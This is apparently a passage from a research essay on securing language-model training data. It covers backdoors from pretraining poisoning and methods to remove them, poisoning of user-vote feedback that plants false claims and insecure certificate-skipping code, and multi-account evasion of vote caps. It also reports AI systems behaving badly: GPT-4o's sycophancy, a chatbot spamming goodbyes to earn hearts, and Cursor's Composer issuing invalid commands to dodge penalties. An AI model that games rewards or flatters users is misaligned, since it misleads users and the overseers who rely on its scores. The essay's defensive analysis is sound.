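Many developers now also add a mid-training phase, in which the model trains on high-quality text between the main pretraining run and post-training. For Olmo 3 this was the extra 100 billion tokens. According to the agent study, which left this phase out, nobody knows how poison would fare in it. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary text about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that included about 1% of documents in which AI systems behave well. The pretrained model chose the misaligned action on 9% of test questions, compared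 with 45% without those documents. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 9% with the documents and 34% without them.

Adding those documents only in mid-training, the last 10% of the text, gave most of the benefit. Late text seems to have an outsized effect, which is encouraging if the mid-training data is trusted but worrying if it is only curated. Tice and colleagues also added documents about badly behaved AI to another model, and after post-training it behaved better than the model with no added documents. So post-training can correct some of the effects of pretraining, at least when its examples address the same subject.

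Besides ordinary post-training, developers could deliberately try to remove backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. Across 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the old trigger began setting off the new backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

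This is promising, but Huang and colleagues planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that the method works on backdoors learned in pretraining. Several backdoors planted together were harder to remove, with about 36% erased at the first step. The team also found traces of the old trigger in one cleaned model's internal activity, even though the model behaved normally.

### What stage separation covers

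Keeping untrusted data out of post-training protects a stage where a few dozen bad examples can be enough to corrupt a model. It also gives the developer a good chance of overriding bad behavior that the vetted examples directly address, such as compliance with plainly harmful requests. It doesn't make a model trained on the open web equivalent to one trained on trusted sources. Under Biba's integrity rules, the weights would keep the web's low rating. A backdoor whose trigger appears in no vetted example can survive every later stage, and the agent study suggests that clean data may even be what makes the backdoor work.

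The study concludes that, because nobody can guarantee clean pretraining data, checking what the agent does is more practical. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command before any harm follows, and software outside the model can block that command. The study lists sandboxes (sealed environments in which the command can do little damage), minimal permissions, lists of approved operations, human confirmation for risky ones, and classifiers that screen each action. These defenses are most useful against ordinary triggers such as normal file paths, because filtering those out of a user's requests would make the agent useless.

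Microsoft gave similar advice after studying a different attack. Its researchers implanted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a finished model, without poisoned data, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft recommends minimal permissions, sandboxes, limits on outbound network traffic and human approval for high-impact actions. It also advises comparing a model's weights with the original version before deployment, which would reveal such an edit but miss a backdoor from pretraining, because the original would already contain it.

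Checks at deployment slow an agent down if it has to wait for approval, and limit what it can do if they cut off its internet access. They also work best when the harm is a single conspicuous act, such as a command that fetches and runs an unknown script. They are less suited to a coding agent that writes a subtle security flaw into a program while doing what its user asked for, or to a chatbot that favours one company's products, which takes no action that a sandbox could block. The agent study did not test whether poisoning can plant flaws tailored to each program, which it describes as a particularly concerning possibility.

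## Training on user feedback

Many developers who otherwise keep untrusted data out of post-training still train on their users' messages and ratings, because no other source is as fresh or shows as directly where the current model fails. But anyone with an account can add to this data, and in post-training a few dozen bad examples can be enough to change a model's behavior.

Developers can use the text of a conversation as prompts or worked examples. Separately, they can use the user's ratings, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or the decision to keep chatting, as a reward signal, which is a score that reinforcement learning trains the model to raise.

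### What the large labs collect

By September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok all trained on consumer conversations unless the user opted out, according to Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*. Anthropic began doing so in 2025, when its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions. It keeps the data of those who agree for five years instead of 30 days. The change does not apply to business, government and education customers or to developers who use its API.

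Opting out of training doesn't always cover feedback. Google still trains on a Gemini chat if the user submits feedback, even with the activity setting off, according to Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*. Google has begun to separate the training switch from the chat history switch, as UA.News' *Google separates Gemini chat history and AI training settings* reports, but training stays on by default. Reports on Meta conflict. Engadget says Meta's US users can't opt out, while Scripps News describes an opt-out switch in Meta's Muse that also covers past conversations.

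Storing user data for training also risks exposing it. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The agents had access to them because the images were training data.

All these settings protect privacy, but they don't separate trusted from untrusted data, because an attacker will leave training switched on. Excluding business customers may even make the remaining data less trustworthy, since a company with a contract is easier to identify than someone with a free account.

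### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, though nobody had attacked the model. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

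A toy example shows how a modest new signal can have this effect. Suppose the training reward is a weighted average, in which w is the weight on user votes:

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × vote score

A frank answer gets a main score of 0.8 and a vote score of 0.5, while a flattering answer gets 0.7 and 0.9. If the vote score has a weight of w = 0.1, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.72. At w = 0.3, the flattering one wins by 0.76 to 0.71. The new signal seems harmless until w passes 0.2, when training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or said that it combines signals this simply.

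OpenAI's checks missed the model's sycophancy, partly because they relied on the same kind of user feedback as the training. Before a release, the company runs an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. It then compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users who reward flattery in training will reward it in the test too. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users in the test liked it.

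OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its release process, saying it would block a launch over behavioural problems, such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional trial phase for some releases. It didn't promise to stop training on votes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Long-term satisfaction should be harder to raise with flattery, but it takes longer to measure.

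### How much weight votes can carry

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives figures from Meta on the effect of increasing the weight on a user signal. The signal was the heart that people can leave on a reply from Meta's chatbot. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, both based on expert annotators' judgements. The researchers tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

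| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Developers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Even the smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 19%.

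Han and colleagues kept hostile feedback in the training data. A light safety filter had made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract that feedback. The safety reward may work when users vote against proper refusals, but it is less likely to help against false claims, since the model that predicts hearts was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

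A later team at Meta gave user votes a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team concluded that thumbs ratings and users' decisions to continue a chat were unsuitable as a direct reward, partly because people give a thumbs-up to polite flattery at the end of a conversation but not to useful clarifying questions. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, and user signals only helped to rank candidate replies for fine-tuning data.

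The twelfth version of Nie and colleagues' model shows how a more trusted data source can expose a problem in a less trusted one. They compared each new model with its predecessor on two sets of conversations, one from the public and one from contractors, researchers and content specialists. Normally the new model wins 50% to 65% of comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on the public conversations but 43.7% on the internal ones, and engagement depth fell by 2.9% with live users. Nie and colleagues now treat a similar gap between the public and internal win rates, or any win rate above 65%, as a warning of overfitting.

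They also limit each AI character to 3% of the conversations they select for training, however popular it is. The limit is meant to keep the data varied, but the same kind of limit on each account would stop a single user from dominating the data.

### One user's votes

A hostile user can deliberately distort the same signal. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker with an ordinary account, who can type prompts and vote on the answers but can't write the answers or edit the training data. They mixed 200 such votes into a training set of 2,000 examples, using a public preference dataset to represent everyone else's feedback. Then they trained Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with KTO, a method that makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

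After training, the model repeated the false claims even when a question contained nothing from the attacker. In two-option tests about an invented animal, it chose the false description 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For plausible but false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The votes also taught the model to write insecure code that skips the check on a website's security certificate, which it did in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding tasks. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

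As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 hostile votes among 10,000 clean examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

Most of these results come from two-option questions, and the attack was much weaker when the model had to answer freely. At most of the doses tested, the model reverted to its earlier knowledge. It gave the false answer 16% of the time when 5,000 of 10,000 votes were hostile, compared with 93% when the researchers put false examples directly into the training data. Letting users vote on answers but not write them is therefore a real defence, at least for facts. The attack still instilled the coding habit, perhaps because the model already knew both ways to write the code and only had to change its preference.

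The attack's effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect was about 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. This looks a good deal weaker than the effect with KTO, though Hillel and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

Their experiment also had no accounts. The claim that one user is enough assumes a real service would accept 100 or 200 votes from one person and train on them directly. Commercial systems may have safeguards that block this, and both Meta systems above put a reward model between the votes and the chatbot.

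### Caps on each account

A cap on votes per account directly undermines that assumption. Hearts are a good example because they are rare. Meta AI users leave one on about 0.1% of messages, and Han and colleagues trained on 100,000 hearts. An account that left 200 hearts would contribute as many as ordinary users do over 200,000 messages. A cap of five per account would barely affect honest users and would cut that account's influence by 97.5%.

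But an attacker can open more accounts. At five votes each, 100 votes take only 20 accounts, which are easy to get if accounts are free. Researchers have studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends limiting each account, making extra accounts more expensive, and looking for voters whose preferences differ from the normal pattern. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that suspicious votes were difficult to filter out thoroughly. Poisoned training feedback may be even harder to detect. Rigging a leaderboard takes many votes for one chatbot, which can stand out from normal voting, but votes about an invented animal have no normal pattern to differ from.

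Another option is to use feedback on a subject only when several unrelated accounts agree, as Carlini and colleagues suggest for claims on the web. This would keep the invented animal out of training, but it would also keep out a vet's correction about a rare cattle disease if nobody else had asked about it. The rule would tend to exclude feedback from specialists and people who use less common languages, which is often the hardest to replace.

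### Raters with reputations

A developer can estimate how far to trust each voter instead of treating them all alike. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability, infers the most likely true preference from their conflicting labels, and scales the training updates accordingly. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) allows the trust value to be negative, so the method can reverse the votes of someone who consistently votes the wrong way.

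These methods suit paid annotators better than the public, because several annotators can judge the same answer, while users mostly rate their own private conversations, which leaves little to compare. The methods also need some outside reference to identify which side is honest, because reversing everyone's trust value and the learned reward together would explain the votes equally well.

Filtering raters can also change what a model learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human ratings and removed the annotators who answered inconsistently. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These changes might be improvements if the inconsistent raters were only adding noise, but a developer who filters raters is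 making a decision about values as well as data quality. Consistent raters aren't necessarily trustworthy either, since a careful attacker is probably more consistent than a tired volunteer.

### Keeping the votes and dropping the text

The strictest control is to pass only totals to training. *Tuning without Peeking* (Labiad, Videau et al., 2025) proposes a method in which the developer makes small changes to a finished model, compares two versions and keeps whichever does better. In principle the comparison could be an A/B test. Training would then receive only the winning version from each round, and no one's prompts or answers.

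They calculate how much hostile voters could achieve. With s votes in each comparison, m of them corrupted, and b comparisons in a row, the chance that the attacker changes the final model is at most

b × (2m + 1) / √(2πs)

For one comparison with a million votes and 100 hostile ones, the limit is 201/2,507, or about 8%. After 100 comparisons the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, and bringing it back to 8% would take ten billion votes per comparison. The formula has to cover cases where the versions are so closely matched that a handful of votes can decide the result.

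The better protection is that votes pass on so little information. A hundred two-way choices carry 100 bits, roughly as much as a dozen typed letters, and hostile voters can only choose among versions that the developer made. They have very little room to teach a model about an invented animal, but honest users can't teach it much either. A majority vote can show that people prefer one version, but it can't pass on a new product name or a corrected fact. Labiad and colleagues tested the method on mathematics benchmarks rather than real votes, and got consistent improvements from a few hundred model evaluations.

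### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has gone furthest towards learning from users as they work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates Composer, its own coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs the result through a set of evaluations. If the evaluations show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

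In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful for a product with many users, but modest. Composer 2, which Cursor trained on simulated coding tasks, scored 61.3% on the company's own benchmark against 44.2% for version 1.5, but that benchmark measures something different from the A/B test, so the two results can't be compared directly.

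Jackson and colleagues found reward hacking here too. Composer issues commands to read files or run programs, and the pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because it could then avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. In another case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits.

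The broken commands show a risk of filtering user data. Filtering a pretraining corpus only removes text, but a model trained on live user feedback can learn what the filter discards and produce more of it when that increases its reward. A rule that dropped all feedback from suspicious sessions could have the same weakness if the model's own behaviour affected which sessions looked suspicious.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training is also safer in one respect, because real users notice when a model cheats, and every attempted hack becomes a bug report. This is convincing for broken commands but much less so for faults that users like or can't see. GPT-4o's users liked its flattery. Code that skips a certificate check runs normally, so users would probably keep it, and the measure of retained edits would reward it.

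The evaluations then have to catch such faults. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the main one, CursorBench, as a set of tasks from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions, which keeps it out of the training data. The people who wrote the tasks are known, so the benchmark comes close to a trusted source. Cursor also has targeted tests, including ones for code quality, following instructions and leaving code alone when the user only asked a question. Developers can use a held-out test like these to reject an update that users liked, but it finds only the faults that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy.

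### The time left to check

The three production systems left very different amounts of time for checking.

| System | Typical time between versions | Checks on a new version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, to April 2025 | Over two months | Offline evaluations, expert testers, small A/B test |
| Meta's character chat model | About a month | Offline evaluations, then a seven-day A/B test |
| Composer, real-time training | As little as five hours | Evaluation suites, including CursorBench |

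Long gaps between updates didn't prevent OpenAI's mistake, because it lacked the right test and overruled the people who had doubts. But some faults take time to appear, whatever the test. OpenAI needed two days after the full release to be sure of the problem. If it had been updating the model every five hours, it would have released nine more versions by then, each trained on reactions to the one before. A seven-day A/B test would span 33 versions, so no developer updating that often could run one on every update.

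Frequent updates also weaken account caps. With nearly 34 updates a week, an account limited to five votes per update can cast about 168 votes, more than the 100 that were enough in Hillel and colleagues' test. The cap has to cover months of training, which requires a record of each account's contributions.

Slow drift is another problem. If an evaluation can only detect drops of two points or more and each update lowers the score by half a point, comparing each version only with the last one will miss the decline, but comparing it with a fixed version from a month ago will reveal it.

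Rollback depends on the same records. OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o because the fault was obvious and recent. A developer who discovers after ten days that one account was hostile has 48 versions to consider. They must return to the one before that account's first vote, which loses everything the model has learned from honest users since. It would also make sense to discard ratings collected while the bad version was live, since users were rating its answers.

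Holding user data back for a few weeks would allow time for these checks, as it would for Wikipedia edits, but the delay could reduce engagement. When Nie and colleagues trained a model on prompts from its latest users, engagement was 10.6% deeper and 1.6% broader than when they trained the same model on prompts from users of earlier versions. A developer could avoid part of that loss by quickly training on capped, aggregated ratings and holding back only the text.

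## Training only on curated sources

A developer can exclude strangers' text and train only on collections whose sources someone has chosen one by one. This is the opposite extreme from training on user feedback, and it comes close to Biba's strict policy.

The best measurements of the drawbacks of training only on curated sources come from a project about copyright. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer can train a good language model on openly licensed text alone. An open licence lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, and the team also accepted works in the public domain. The curation took two years, according to EleutherAI's announcement, *The Common Pile v0.1*. The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma on the curated text, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

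### Thirty sources

The raw collection holds 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources. Filtering and deduplication cut it to 1.8 terabytes, mostly by shrinking the source code from 4.8 terabytes to 0.26. At about four bytes per token, that leaves roughly 460 billion tokens.

To choose the mix, Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of the larger sources and gave more weight to those whose models scored well. They also repeated the better sources up to six times to reach a trillion tokens. The table shows the eight largest sources in the mix.

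| Source | Share of Comma's tokens | Passes | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-access research papers | 27.4% | 6 | Researchers, through journals and preprint sites |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 13.5% | 6 | Anyone |
| Source code | 13.0% | 2 | Anyone who publishes a repository |
| Creative Commons web pages | 8.7% | 6 | The owners of approved sites and their contributors |
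| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 8.6% | 6 | Anyone |
| GitHub discussions | 6.1% | 6 | Anyone with an account |
| US patents | 4.1% | 0.25 | Applicants |
| PubMed Central medical papers | 3.7% | 1 | Researchers, mostly through journals |

The other 22 sources include court decisions, parliamentary debates, old books and transcribed videos. The web pages come from Common Crawl, but only from domains on an allowlist. To build it, the team searched 52 crawls for Creative Commons notices, manually checked the 1,000 domains with the most text, and kept the 537 where the licence covered all the writing.

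### An open licence is not a trust boundary

Licences govern what readers may do with a text, regardless of who wrote it. About 30% of Comma's tokens come from sources where anyone can write: Stack Exchange, GitHub discussions, the Wikimedia sites, a large collection of other wikis, a recipe site and the chat channels of the Ubuntu software project. Including code repositories raises the figure to 43%.

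Selecting by licence probably increases this share. Wikis and forums with thousands of contributors need a licence that lets everyone reuse everyone else's text, while newspapers and publishers, which employ editors, usually keep their copyright. The licence rule also admits publishers that a developer might distrust for other reasons. Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, is included because it publishes under a Creative Commons licence. News is only 0.04% of the mix, but that is still 380 million tokens.

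Some of the collection methods also leave out corrections. Kandpal and colleagues took the latest version of each Wikimedia page from the March 2025 export, so they included any bad edit that was still on a page when Wikimedia copied it. The archive they used for GitHub discussions has no record of edits, so each comment appears as its author first posted it. For Stack Exchange, they relied partly on copies uploaded by volunteers.

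Leaving out most of the web also concentrates the risk in the remaining sources. Wikimedia sites supply 8.6% of Comma's tokens, about 200 times the share that Wikipedia and Wikibooks have in Olmo 3's mix. A sentence planted there therefore has far more weight in training.

The project does improve security in some ways. The team distributes the text itself instead of a list of addresses, so nobody can change it by buying an expired domain. The team also investigated where texts came from, because people often repost works they don't own under a free licence, a practice called licence laundering. It dropped several large sources with unreliable licence information and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. A security team could build on the resulting records, but would still have to find out who can change each source.

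### Where the Comma models lag

The team compared Comma with models of the same size that other developers had trained on the same number of tokens, mostly from the web. The table includes two Meta models from 2023 and a newer model with a much larger training budget. The fourth column leaves out the two coding tests.

| Model | Training tokens | Average of 11 tests | Average without coding | HellaSwag | PIQA |
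|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 | 62.6 | 70.8 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 76.2 | 77.2 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 | 77.0 | 78.2 |

Both Comma models have a higher overall average than the Llama model trained on the same amount of text, but without the coding tests they trail by 1 to 1.5 points. They do well on school and university knowledge and badly on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of physical objects. Kandpal and colleagues cite earlier research in which HellaSwag scores depended heavily on training text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports. Comma's collection of papers, patents and court rulings contains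 little text of this kind.

A later comparison, *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025), found a larger gap between identical 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens from different datasets. Training on FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational value, gave an average of 57% across 11 tests, compared with 50% for Comma's dataset and 47% for the English part of Common Corpus, another openly licensed collection. Training on a trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu raised its average only to 60%, so the 7-point gap between FineWeb-Edu and Comma's dataset was more than twice the 3-point gain from more than tripling the tokens.

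One mostly open dataset came close to FineWeb-Edu. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes 211 billion tokens of permissively licensed text and other text that its makers consider legally low-risk. A model trained on it scored 56%, but most of that strength came from two tests that favour models trained on instructions and reasoning exercises. On the other nine tests, it scored 59% against FineWeb-Edu's 64%. Much of the dataset is synthetic, so it avoids some of the copyright problem by relying on other models' output.

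### How many tokens a model needs

At about 20 tokens per parameter, the compute-optimal ratio that Souly and colleagues used, a model with 70 billion parameters needs

20 × 70 billion = 1.4 trillion tokens

The filtered Common Pile would cover this in about three passes, and a single pass could provide enough data for a 23-billion-parameter model. By this standard, an openly licensed corpus is large enough to train a fairly big model.

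Developers now go far beyond that ratio, because a small model trained for longer costs more to train but less to run. Qwen3 8B trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 4,500 per parameter. Training on that many tokens from the filtered Common Pile would take 78 passes through it.

*Will we run out of data?* (Epoch AI, 2024) gives the usual estimate of the public stock of usable human-written text, about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. In the underlying paper, first published in 2022, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast that if trends continued, then sometime between 2026 and 2032 developers would be training on about as much text as exists. The filtered Common Pile is about 0.15% of the central estimate.

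The leading companies don't publish their training mixtures, so it is hard to say how much of a frontier corpus a curated-only policy would exclude. Dropping general Common Crawl pages would remove 76.1% of Olmo 3's training tokens. If Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens included no repeated text, replacing them with the Common Pile would shrink the corpus by nearly 99%.

The supply of open text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. But *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that web data grows roughly linearly while training computation grows exponentially. It lists non-English text, good code, mathematics and medicine as especially scarce. Kandpal and colleagues filtered out most non-English text, so a developer who wants a multilingual model would have to start from different data.

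### Filtering the web harder

A less drastic policy is to train on only the best parts of the web crawl. This improves models. When Kandpal and colleagues trained small models on 28 billion tokens each, the model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus, scored 43.7% on average, compared with 40.9% for the lightly filtered OSCAR and 40.8% for Comma's dataset.

Heavy filtering does little for security. Olmo 3's filters removed 96% of the crawled documents, but planted comments passed them about as often as real ones.

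Filtering seems to cause only a modest loss of topics. In Nezhurina and colleagues' tests, models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 77% on easy science questions, against 67% for models trained on C4, an older web corpus. On HellaSwag, the C4 models were ahead by one point. Filtering by quality score also doesn't seem to favour old pages, because Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) found in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that average scores in two large web corpora were nearly constant from year to year.

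### Repeating the good text

A developer can also train on a small, well-checked corpus several times. According to the summary of earlier work in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), up to about four passes work almost as well as training on the same amount of new text. Further passes still help until about 16, and the gains end at around 40. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also treats the useful size of a corpus as limited, however many times it is repeated.

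Four passes over the filtered Common Pile yield 1.8 trillion tokens. Matching the 5.93 trillion tokens used to train the smaller Olmo 3 model would take 13 passes, which is in the range of diminishing returns. Kandpal and colleagues trained their model on 2 trillion tokens by running through the same mix twice, which meant up to 16 passes over some sources. They believe a mix designed for that many tokens would have done better.

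The limit may not be the same for every corpus. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports pretraining runs on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, with 100 passes over each. The measure was the effective reuse rate:

effective reuse rate = amount of new text that gives the same loss in one pass ÷ size of the repeated dataset

For example, if repeating 2 billion tokens worked as well as training on 10 billion new ones, the rate would be 5. The rate rose with dataset size before levelling off. This is encouraging for a corpus of 460 billion tokens, but that is more than 200 times the size of the largest dataset the researchers repeated.

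The main security advantage of repeating curated text is that it adds no new writers. It also adds no new topics, languages or recent events, although *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* cites evidence that good text in another language can partly make up for a shortage in the target language.

Repetition may also strengthen any poison already in the corpus. If Souly and colleagues are right that the number of separate weight updates matters, training on a poisoned document six times produces six updates. If repeats count as much as new documents, 42 planted documents in a source used six times would have about the same effect as 250 used once. This is a guess about how repeats behave, but it is a good reason to check the most repeated sources first.

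### Rewriting web text

Developers increasingly have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose and train on the result. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) introduces FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text, slightly more than the filtered Common Pile contains.

Rewriting web text can also produce good training data. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model project that used Qwen3-8B to rewrite 84 billion tokens of mediocre web text in the style of expert textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. Models trained only on the resulting 73 billion tokens did about as well as models trained on pages that were better to begin with. The team thinks the missing tokens were mostly repetitive, colloquial or non-educational. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) likens this kind of rewriting to aggressive filtering,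 and it probably reduces coverage in a similar way, starting with everyday speech. The rewritten text is as recent as the original pages.

Rewriting gives more protection than quality filtering, but how much depends on the kind of poison. Graf and colleagues planted each of four kinds in about 260 to 310 documents that had passed every filter, then had GPT-4o mini rewrite the documents paragraph by paragraph. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents. When the planted text paired a nonsense trigger with an answer to a harmful request, the answer survived in 70% and the trigger in 6.7%. Claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%.

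A backdoor works only if its trigger survives rewriting, so an attacker who uses a nonsense string as the trigger would have to plant about 15 times as many documents as without rewriting. An attacker planting a false claim would need only about 1.5 times as many. Triggers made of ordinary text, like the file paths in the agent study, would probably survive more often than nonsense strings.

A developer can also rewrite a trusted corpus to get more training text from it. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) tests models on several rewritten versions of each real document, mixed with the originals. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a system that alternates between training a model and generating new text. It rewards the generator for staying faithful to the source document and for covering what the model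 hasn't yet learned.

Using a model to generate synthetic text from court decisions or medical papers could add volume without adding text from new outside writers. However, the model also shapes the text, and if its developer trained it on the open web, some of the web's influence comes back in. Kandpal and colleagues left out synthetic text altogether, but for a legal reason, since nobody has settled whether a developer may openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

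### The cost of old text

A corpus that takes two years to curate is out of date before anyone trains on it. Thomas and colleagues measured how much this matters by pretraining a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of web text in three corpora, then testing every model on every year. They subtracted the loss (prediction error) of a model trained on the test year itself:

excess loss = loss of a model trained on year s, tested on year t − loss of a model trained and tested on year t

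The excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew steadily with the gap between them. Old models did worse on new text than new models did on old text. Performance did not drop suddenly after a certain age, so a delay of a few weeks for checking probably reduces it very little, whereas using an archive frozen for five years reduces it considerably more.

Old text can also make a model worse when newer text is available. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all web text up to a given date with models trained on only the last five years of it. The models trained on recent text usually predicted the following year's web pages and medical papers better, though neither group had a clear advantage on physics and mathematics preprints. In another test, they fine-tuned a model to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability, using examples from either all past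 years or only the latest year. Using only the latest year's examples raised accuracy on the next year's cases by 2.6 percentage points on average. Thomas and colleagues recommend sampling old data less often, not discarding it.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish from before 1918, reviews earlier findings that making a model larger doesn't repair the loss in performance on newer text and that further training on recent text recovers only part of it. It also covers extreme examples of frozen corpora, including the one used for TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913. Nobody can add to the writing of that period, so an attacker would have to tamper with the scans or digitised files. But the corpus supplies only about 7.5 tokens per parameter, and the training data contains nothing about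 the last hundred years.

The Common Pile is much more recent than that. The team gathered most of it in late 2024, but it has little coverage of recent events, with news making up 0.04% of the mix. A developer could add new text each year, though *TiC-LM* (2025) found that models trained only on newer web crawls forget much of the older material. Mixing old text back in prevents this and improves performance on stable subjects such as mathematics, but it can hurt performance on fast-changing ones such as the programming library PyTorch.

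The makers of the collection could also keep adding to it, as *Dynaword* (2025) proposes for openly licensed datasets, but every update would need the same checks as the original. *Dynaword* also criticises Common Corpus for scanning errors and for having no public record of how its makers processed it, which makes it hard to validate.

### Narrow models and general ones

Curated-only training looks feasible for a model with a narrow job. After filtering, the Common Pile's books, court and government records (excluding patents), and two large collections of research papers total about 608 gigabytes, or 152 billion tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters needs 140 billion tokens at the compute-optimal ratio. Most of the writers went through a publisher, journal or public office, although these vary in how strictly they check, and the papers include some preprints.

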